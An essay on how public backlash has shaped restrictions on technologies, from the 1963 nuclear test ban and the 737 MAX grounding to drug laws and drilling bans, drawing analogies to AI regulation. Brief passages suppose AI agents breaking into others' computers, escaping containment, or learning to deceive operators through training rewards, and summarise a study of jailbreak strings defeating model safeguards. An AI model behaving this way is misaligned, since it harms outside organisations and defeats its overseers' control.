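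## What did the outcry over nuclear fallout stop?

In the 1950s, nuclear tests spread radioactive material around the world, and people in many countries protested. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and they kept the agreement. But they moved their tests underground and went on developing nuclear weapons for almost thirty years.

### From Castle Bravo to a protest movement

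On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons). That was almost twice what the testers had expected and about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The wind shifted and blew fallout, the radioactive debris of the explosion, over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. *The Bravo Accident* reports that 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 fishermen on the boat received significant exposure. Radiation contributed to the death of one of the fishermen.

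The Lucky Dragon drew public attention to fallout, but smaller doses reached nearly everyone. Strontium-90 in the fallout settled on grass and passed into cows' milk. Because it behaves like calcium in the body, it ended up in children's bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

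Scientists led much of the opposition. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year, researchers and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Early results in 1961 showed that the amount was rising. That November, thousands of women in dozens of American cities held a one-day strike against testing and the arms race.

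The protesters were probably right that the tests were dangerous. Burr and Montford cite a US government study completed in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Nobody could have identified the victims individually, because their cancers looked like any others.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments worried about their reputations as well as radiation. In May 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his advisers that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He was interested in a halt to testing, but the AEC and the Pentagon wanted to continue. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was stopping on its own, which put the United States under great political pressure. That August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same.

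All three held last-minute tests before the moratorium began that autumn. The number of nuclear explosions worldwide rose from 55 in 1957 to 116 in 1958, according to *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

The moratorium covered underground tests as well as atmospheric ones, so while it lasted it stopped more testing than the later treaty did. Weapons research continued. The American weapons laboratories stayed open and pressed for permission to test again. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) records that engineers also kept planning to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, and experimented with ordinary explosives in the meantime. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

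The moratorium delayed testing but did not reduce it for long. It rested on an informal understanding and lasted about 34 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The world total reached 178 tests in 1962, the highest for any year. Even including the quiet years, the world averaged about 74 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, well above the 1957 figure.

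### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The three governments had begun negotiating a permanent ban on all tests when the moratorium started. Their main difficulty was detecting violations. An explosion in the atmosphere releases debris that aircraft can collect far away. An underground explosion mostly produces a tremor, which a seismograph can record, but the tremor from a small explosion can look like an earthquake.

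In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They thought it could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, or a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. In January 1959, American officials announced that new data showed underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The announcement was mistaken, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

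The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and for a time it refused to allow any.

The number of visits greatly affected the chance of finding a secret test. If a country secretly held five tests in a year and inspectors chose which tremors to investigate at random, 20 visits would give them about a 67 per cent chance of reaching the site of at least one test, while three visits would give them about a 14 per cent chance. Intelligence reports could improve those odds by helping inspectors choose where to look.

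By early 1963 the gap had narrowed. President Kennedy would consider five or six inspections, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not go above three. Better seismographs alone might not have settled the dispute, because the two sides also had other reasons for their positions. Eisenhower had hoped that inspectors would help open up Soviet society. Khrushchev regarded them as spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

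In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, concluded that a ban allowing underground tests would not require on-site inspections, as the U.S. State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* shows. Khrushchev had proposed a limited ban earlier that month to avoid such inspections, according to the Arms Control Association.

One of the idea's earliest supporters, AEC head John McCone, wanted testing to continue. More than four years earlier, in January 1959, he had suggested banning atmospheric tests while allowing underground ones until the two sides agreed on how to verify a ban. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought this politically impossible because the Soviet Union could walk out and blame the United States. But that April Eisenhower proposed something close to McCone's plan. The Soviet Union rejected it and held out for a complete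 ban.

### How much did the protests contribute?

Diplomacy explains why agreement came in 1963 better than the protests do, because fallout had alarmed people for years and a limited ban had been on offer since 1959. The United States and the Soviet Union were close to a broader agreement in May 1960, but relations collapsed when the Soviets shot down an American spy plane. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both more interested in a treaty. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June 1963, and Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with China, had reason to want better relations with the United States.

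Both governments also wanted a test ban for a reason unrelated to fallout, which was that it might discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to restrain China. The Soviet Union worried about West Germany.

But the protests help explain why leaders wanted a ban at all. Dulles asked in 1958 whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation", and Burr and Montford write that years of campaigning by activists helped win wide public approval for the treaty. The Senate approved it on September 24, 1963, by 80 to 19.

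It is harder to say whether protest or ease of verification determined which tests the treaty banned. Atmospheric tests released debris that both frightened the public and made the tests detectable, so the tests people most wanted to stop were also the easiest to police.

The military sacrifice was limited too. The United States already conducted 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 underground. Kennedy argued for the treaty by saying that neither side's tests since 1959 had substantially altered the strategic balance. Even so, the Joint Chiefs set conditions about future testing and monitoring before they supported the treaty.

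The treaty did not take effect until October 10, 1963, more than nine and a half years after Castle Bravo. From 1955 until then, the three governments conducted 386 more tests in the atmosphere or under water.

### What stopped and what continued

The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It doesn't limit the number or size of underground explosions, and it leaves countries free to design, build and deploy nuclear weapons.

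The table shows the Stockholm institute's counts of American and Soviet tests in the years around the treaty. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
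| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The US Department of Energy classes the four atmospheric tests of 1963 as joint tests with Britain, but its yearly totals otherwise match these.

In the five years before 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union conducted 355 tests, 271 of them in the atmosphere. In the five years after, they conducted 304, all underground. The treaty seems to have affected them differently. American testing rose by a quarter, from 183 to 229, while Soviet testing fell by more than half, from 172 to 75. The Soviet Union had held only two underground tests before the treaty, so it may have needed time to learn the technique. The earlier totals would also have been higher without the moratorium.

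Underground testing continued until 1990 in the Soviet Union and 1992 in the United States. About two-thirds of all the two countries' tests took place after 1963. From 1976 they observed a 150-kiloton limit on underground explosions, a hundredth of the size of Castle Bravo but ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The treaty did much more to reduce fallout. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that the average person received 0.11 millisieverts (11 millirem) from atmospheric tests in 1963, the worst year. That is roughly seven times the estimated average dose from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to people living within 50 miles. By the 1990s, the yearly dose from the old tests had fallen below 0.006 millisieverts.

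The air cleared fairly quickly, because debris stayed in the atmosphere for a little over a year on average. By the mid-1980s the monitoring network could no longer detect strontium-90 in the air. It lasted longer in the ground, where the amount peaked around 1970 and had fallen by less than half by 2000. Some underground tests also leaked radioactive material.

France and China never signed the treaty. After 1963 France conducted 46 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China conducted 23, the last in 1980. From 1968, Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90 fallout in the northern hemisphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout in the Pacific. In 1975 France moved its tests underground, as the superpowers had done, and conducted another 147 there.

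Public pressure on the superpowers weakened after the treaty, as campaigns against testing lost supporters and many activists turned to the Vietnam War. Underground tests became routine, and they gave parents no reason to worry about fallout in milk. Large protests against nuclear weapons returned in the early 1980s, but the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing at the end of the decade.

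### Was the treaty a first step towards a full ban?

Supporters of the treaty could reply that it was meant only as a start. In the treaty, the three governments accepted the goal of ending all nuclear test explosions "for all time", as the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. Clinton (1999), in *President Clinton's Remarks on Ratification*, called the treaty a first step towards a complete ban. The US State Department, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, says the treaty had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons but set an important precedent for arms control.

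The superpowers later signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and the limit on underground explosions in 1974. In 1996 governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in every environment. It has not entered into force because it lacks ratification by nine countries whose approval it needs, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nevertheless, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, lists no test since 1998 by any country except North Korea, whose most recent was in 2017.

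So the partial ban didn't prevent a much broader halt, and it may have made one easier to negotiate. But the broader treaty came 33 years later, and Soviet and American testing stopped only as the Cold War ended. When other countries proposed in 1988 to extend the 1963 treaty to underground tests, the United States strongly opposed it. The first treaty had removed the fallout, and with it the public's most immediate reason to demand a second. Even a complete test ban lets countries keep the weapons they have.

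### When a backlash removes only a side effect

The fallout protests reduced the contamination that people could measure in milk and teeth. The weapons programmes survived because they could continue without causing that contamination. Bomb designers could learn much of what they needed from underground explosions, although these cost more, so officials who wanted to keep testing could support a ban on fallout.

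AI companies could make a similar concession. Suppose that AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers during training, and an angry public demanded action. A law could require companies to keep the agents on isolated machines. If the isolation worked, the break-ins would stop, but the companies could still use AI to develop more capable models, so they might even support the law.

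The separation might be harder to achieve with AI than with nuclear tests, because a capable AI agent might look for a way out of its containment, which a bomb in a shaft can't do. If companies kept failing to contain their agents, people could decide that the only reliable way to prevent the harm was to stop building such systems. A company that prevented the break-ins would be more like the weapons laboratories after 1963, when the public had much less reason to object to their work.

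## What happens to a technology when one product is grounded?

In a product-level halt, a government stops only the product that caused an accident and lets the rest of the industry continue. The halt of the Boeing 737 MAX was unusually long. After two crashes killed 346 people, the aircraft could not carry passengers in the United States for more than twenty months. Airlines kept flying other aircraft, and Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, delivered more planes than before.

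### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both planes were 737 MAXs, a model that had entered service less than two years before the second crash.

The same software forced both aircraft down. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward, so in a few unusual manoeuvres the pilot's control column would have felt lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

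The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that MCAS relied on only one of the two available sensors. That sensor gave false readings on both flights. If the pilots corrected the tail with their electric switches, MCAS could move it again five seconds later. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote, MCAS pushed the Lion Air aircraft's nose down more than 20 times. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

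### Why the first crash grounded nothing

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault but let them keep flying. The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the fault the day before the crash, and its crew had cut power to the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same. But the House Transportation Committee points out that a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, had recognised the problem and told the crew what to do.

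In December 2018 the FAA estimated that an eventual fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over thirty years if Boeing never fixed MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the risk depended only on the number of aircraft flying, a fleet of about 350 would have had roughly a 2 per cent chance of another crash in those seven months.

The forecast assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, but one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had already crashed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance. Boeing could find no record of having told the agency about this result.

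In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between that crash and the second one.

### How the grounding spread between countries

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its MAXs on the day of the second crash. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the model on March 11, and Indonesia followed nine hours later. The FAA said the same day that it had no grounds for action. Australia, Singapore, India, Britain and the European Union acted on March 12. European officials said it was unusual for such a new aircraft to have two fatal accidents in less than six months.

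The FAA waited for evidence that the crashes had a common cause, and grounded the MAX on March 13, when satellite tracking data and wreckage from the crash site suggested they did. Canada did the same, a day after its transport minister said he would fly on a MAX. By March 18, all 387 MAXs in service had been grounded.

The US restriction came three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. Other governments were willing to act on a suspicious coincidence, but the FAA wanted some evidence of how the two crashes were connected.

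### Repairs, a new law and the cost to Boeing

In November 2018 a Boeing official told an American pilots' union that the MCAS changes might take about six weeks. The FAA did not lift its grounding order until November 18, 2020.

Under the new design, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't move the tail so far that pilots lose control. Airlines had to install the software, separate some wiring and test the sensors on every aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) notes that they also had to give pilots simulator training. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) adds that the agency's own inspectors would check each newly built MAX in person.

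Other regulators made their own decisions rather than accept the FAA's. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency reviewed the design itself and summarised its review in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume 737 MAX passenger flights until January 2023, 46 months after the grounding. The pandemic and poor relations with the United States may have prolonged the delay.

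In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work, and the law gave the agency more control over who did it. The law also required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. Boeing could still develop new aircraft. The law barred the FAA from certifying new models after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, but Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that were going to miss the deadline.

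The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and in 2019 customers cancelled 183 orders for the MAX. The company stopped building it for several months in 2020, when the pandemic was also reducing demand for aircraft. But Boeing delivered 440 MAXs in 2025, compared with 256 in 2018, the last full year before the grounding.

The 737 NG kept flying throughout because it does not have MCAS. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, up from 800 the year before.

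### Why the halt stayed with the MAX

Investigators could identify the fault and which aircraft had it. Grounding the 737 NG or an Airbus would not have prevented another MCAS failure. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded only the MAX 9s with that kind of panel, for about three weeks.

Airlines also had substitutes for the MAX. It had been operating about 8,600 flights a week, so the grounding caused real disruption, but most passengers could travel on other planes. This made the halt tolerable and removed much of the pressure to end it before the repairs were ready.

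Finally, the FAA already had the power to ground an aircraft within a day, while Congress took more than 21 months after the second crash to pass a law in response. The FAA also approves aircraft one design at a time, so grounding a single design was natural.

The House committee found a wider problem with how aircraft were certified. In early 2019 FAA staff reviewed MCAS and concluded that it complied with the agency's regulations. If a compliant aircraft could be so dangerous, other aircraft approved under the same system might have hidden faults too. Governments responded by reforming certification, but every other model kept flying.

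### Self-driving cars and ChatGPT

Three AI products went through comparable halts before 2026. The response lag in the table is the time from the incident to the day a binding restriction took effect.

| Product | Trigger | Response lag | Length of the halt | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving cars | Fatal crash in Arizona, March 18, 2018 | 8 days, though Uber stopped at once | 9 months; never resumed in Arizona | Some paused briefly; Waymo opened a taxi service near Phoenix that December |
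| Cruise's driverless taxis | Crash in San Francisco, October 2, 2023 | 22 days | Permanent; the taxi business closed in December 2024 | Waymo kept its permits and expanded |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data leak, March 20, 2023 | About 10 days | 4 weeks | No general block on chatbots |

Uber's self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for a second, because Uber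 had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

Uber suspended testing in all five places where it operated. By late May it had closed its Arizona programme, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018). It changed the software to retain the record of an object's movement and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018.

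Arizona stopped only Uber's self-driving cars. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators found state bodies had collected no safety information from self-driving companies. Officials therefore had little basis for judging whether other companies' cars had similar faults, which could have been a reason to stop those cars too.

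A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had not disclosed the dragging. Because the case concerned Cruise's honesty as well as its technology, officials had less reason to suspect Waymo. General Motors, which owned Cruise, had spent more than $10 billion on the company by the time it gave up on driverless taxis. Waymo was then providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

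Italy's action against ChatGPT is harder to attribute to a fault specific to one product. A bug in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. But the Italian data protection authority also objected that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. Other companies also trained models on text from the internet, so the objection to training could have applied to much of the industry, but the authority acted only against ChatGPT. OpenAI restored access after it added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Regulators elsewhere in Europe opened inquiries but did not block ChatGPT, whereas regulators almost everywhere grounded the MAX within days.

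### What would make a halt spread to a whole technology?

A second incident involving another company's product would be the clearest reason to suspect a shared fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI model's dangerous behaviour comes from methods all the leading companies use. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that another company's model will cause a similar incident within a year. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent. A second incident within that year would raise the probability of a shared cause to about 81 per cent, while a year without one would lower it to about 18 per cent.

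A regulator might also extend a halt to other products if nobody could explain the first incident, because it would not know which products were safe. But it would need the power to stop them all. A body that issues permits to individual companies can suspend one permit quickly, while halting the whole industry might take many separate decisions or a new law.

In nuclear power, halts have spread beyond the design that failed. The licensing pause after Three Mile Island covered every new plant, and Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. An earthquake or tsunami could threaten reactors of many designs, and the Fukushima accident had damaged confidence in the regulators as well as in the plant.

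A shared fault also makes a halt more disruptive, because customers have no safe substitute. When the MAX was grounded, airlines could replace some of its flights with flights on other aircraft. If every modern airliner had used MCAS, regulators would have had a stronger safety reason to ground them all, but doing so would have stopped most air travel. They would probably have been under great pressure to find a temporary repair.

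### Is an AI model more like an aircraft type or a shared method?

A general AI model resembles an aircraft type in some ways. One company develops and names it, and can usually withdraw it if it runs on the company's own servers. Many customers can switch to a competitor's model much faster than an airline can replace an aircraft. Some faults also affect only one product, such as the bug that exposed ChatGPT conversations.

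When a model acquires dangerous behaviour in training, there is usually no single component to repair, as there was with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. Leading developers also train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. If one model learned to deceive its operators because deception earned it better scores in training, competitors that used similar scoring might produce models that do the same.

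There is evidence that the same weakness can affect some models much more than others. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of freely downloadable models also worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strings succeeded about two-thirds of the time against one Google model but only about 2 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. A regulator who saw results like these could withdraw the most vulnerable model and leave the others in use, even though all of them shared the weakness.

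A fault in the software around a general model is therefore like a fault in one aircraft type. A fault that comes from training is more like a fault in a shared method, which gives governments a better reason to stop the whole technology. However, Italy's treatment of ChatGPT and the FAA's treatment of other Boeing aircraft suggest that governments may still stop one product and ask the rest of the industry to improve.

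Stopping a product may not stop its developer's work. Boeing kept building MAXs for about ten months after the grounding began, and parked the ones it couldn't deliver. An AI company could still use a withdrawn model in its own research, while Boeing had little use for the parked aircraft.

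## Which restrictions last after public anger fades?

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress changed how the government approves aircraft but did not forbid new ones. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulation follows a tragedy or a scandal. Such regulation usually allows an activity but requires tests, licences, reports or inspections. Drug companies and shipowners still operate under rules that began this way. A few outright prohibitions have also lasted for decades, but they did not begin with a disaster.

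### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had wanted a stronger law for years. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill in June 1933 to tighten the rules on food, medicines and cosmetics. The Senate passed a version in 1935, but an attempt to reconcile it with the House version failed in 1936 because the two chambers disagreed about which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in 1937.

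None of these versions required companies to get approval before selling a drug. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the law professor David Cavers recalls that he and the other drafters had to preserve the FDA's existing role of catching offenders after the fact. He thought a licensing system would not have been politically feasible.

In the summer of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections that patients had used safely as a tablet. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then distributed 240 gallons. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists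 searched for the medicine, and they recovered all but about six gallons. The FDA could seize it only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

Congress then added a section to the bill requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. The new section was the disaster's main effect on the bill, since Cavers thought the deaths could well have happened under the earlier versions.

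It is less clear how much public anger mattered. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, credits a public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. But Cavers writes that the public knew little or nothing about the bill. The New York Times apparently put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still asking the FDA what had happened to it. People could have been horrified by the deaths without following the legislation. Cavers also thought the affected industries were afraid to defeat the bill completely because their customers might stop trusting them.

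Companies kept introducing drugs under the new law. If the FDA did not reject an application within sixty days, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* reports more than 6,000 applications. Sulfanilamide itself stayed on sale, though patients now needed a prescription.

### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The next major drug law also began as a bill about something else. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the high prices drug companies charged for new medicines of doubtful value. He wanted to require companies to prove that their drugs worked, but by 1962 his bill was losing momentum.

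Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had meanwhile caused thousands of birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market because she thought the manufacturer had not tested it adequately. But the law barely regulated experimental use, and the American company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, counts ten babies with deformities from these tablets, while the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives seventeen.

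Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962. Both houses passed his bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it that October. Because of thalidomide, Congress had added controls on experiments to the bill. Companies had to send the FDA a testing plan before giving a new drug to people, and doctors generally had to obtain the patients' consent. The law also required proof that a drug worked, which Kefauver had wanted before the scandal, although nobody disputed that thalidomide worked as a sedative. The law left out his proposals to weaken drug patents.

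Companies continued to develop drugs, though more slowly. The FDA even approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against use in pregnancy.

### The Titanic and safety at sea

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, it was legally carrying lifeboats for only about half of the people on board. British rules set the number by a ship's tonnage, and the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the Titanic's size. In 1911, an official committee had recommended extending the scale, but it had not asked for enough lifeboats for everyone on board. The United States already required a radio on ocean-going passenger ships carrying 50 or more people.

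After the Titanic sank, killing more than 1,500 people, Britain invited other governments to a conference. Thirteen countries attended, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. In January 1914 they adopted a convention that covered watertight bulkheads, fire safety, radio and a North Atlantic ice patrol. HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* explains that the convention also required regular drills and lifeboats for everyone on board.

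The First World War then interrupted ratification. The UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* records that the treaty took effect on July 1, 1915, but Phillips and Sirkar (2012), in *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*, say it never came into force as intended, because many countries suspended ratification. It may have bound a few governments on paper. Countries adopted a second convention in 1929 and the current one in 1974 (IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*).

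The rules therefore survived a long interruption, during which a world war occupied the public's attention. They also allowed passenger shipping to continue. The Titanic's sister ship, the Olympic, got more lifeboats and carried passengers until 1935.

### A drilling ban that ended early

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Forty days later, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in water more than 500 feet deep. The moratorium halted 36 rigs, according to Democracy Now!'s *US Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010), but existing wells could keep producing oil.

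Companies that served the rigs sued on June 7 and won an injunction against the ban on June 22, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016). The judge did not accept that one rig's failure made every other rig dangerous, and asked whether one dangerous aeroplane made all aeroplanes dangerous. Bailey's *Court halts moratorium* reports that the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, promised an appeal and a new version of the ban the next day. The new version, issued on July 12, covered rigs according to their equipment instead of the depth of the water.

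Salazar lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Business leaders had complained about its economic effects (PBS's *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling* (2010)). Environmental groups accused the White House of giving in to political pressure three weeks before elections, and the NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) objected that nobody yet knew what had caused the spill.

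The conditions for resuming drilling mattered almost as much as the ban. Operators had to show that they could contain a blowout, and an independent expert had to confirm that the equipment for sealing a well could cut through the drill pipe. Industry advocates told The Washington Times (2010) that the new rules would keep rigs idle for months, and they were right. The ban lasted about four and a half months, and the government took about as long again to approve the first deepwater well of the kind it had banned, at the end of February 2011.

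After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, changes to rig inspection outlasted the US moratorium on deepwater drilling. In 2011 the government created a separate safety agency, so that officials who sold drilling leases no longer inspected the rigs. It relaxed some drilling rules in 2019 but still required companies to have equipment ready to contain a blowout.

### Three prohibitions that lasted

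European restrictions on genetically modified crops began without proven harm to consumers. The European Union had approved a few crops by 1998, but mad cow disease had recently damaged public trust in food regulators. Several governments blocked further approvals, and the EU approved no new genetically modified product until 2004. The World Trade Organization later ruled that the delay broke trade rules.

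The EU then resumed approving genetically modified crops for import, but European farmers still grow almost none apart from one kind of maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban cultivation without proving that a crop was dangerous, and more than half of them did. Europe still imports large amounts of genetically modified soya for animal feed, and farmers elsewhere grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

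The American ban on supersonic flight over land was a response to noise. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with the sonic booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, still crossed the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003 because it could slow down before reaching the American coast. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so it also excluded quieter designs. In June 2025, 52 years after the ban began, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

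Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that future generations can inherit. Many countries had banned its use in pregnancy before anyone could do it safely, and a 1997 European treaty prohibited it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. Laboratory research on embryos continued in some countries, and regulators have approved treatments that edit patients' own blood cells. The norm against using germline editing in pregnancy still holds in most places, though American start-ups have raised money to develop embryo editing.

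### Why these bans outlasted the drilling moratorium

| Prohibition | Demand for the activity | Substitute | Who lost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Low among shoppers | Ordinary seed, imported feed | Seed companies, many of them foreign | Easy, with a genetic test |
| Supersonic flight over the United States | Low at the likely fares | Slower aircraft | A few manufacturers and airlines | Easy, from the boom |
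| Germline editing | Very low | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | A few researchers and clinics | Hard if everyone involved keeps quiet |
| Deepwater drilling in the Gulf | High | Oil from elsewhere | Rig owners, service companies and local workers | Easy |

Ease of detection doesn't explain why some bans last longer than others. The drilling ban ended within months even though rigs are easy to spot, while most countries still forbid germline editing, which is easier to hide. The availability of substitutes doesn't fully explain it either, because the drilling ban ended even though refineries could buy oil elsewhere.

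In every case, the losses fell mainly on a fairly small group, which can work against a ban because people with a lot to lose have good reason to organise. Gulf companies went to court within nine days. Seed companies also fought back, but many had their headquarters outside Europe, and European politicians had few of their workers to worry about.

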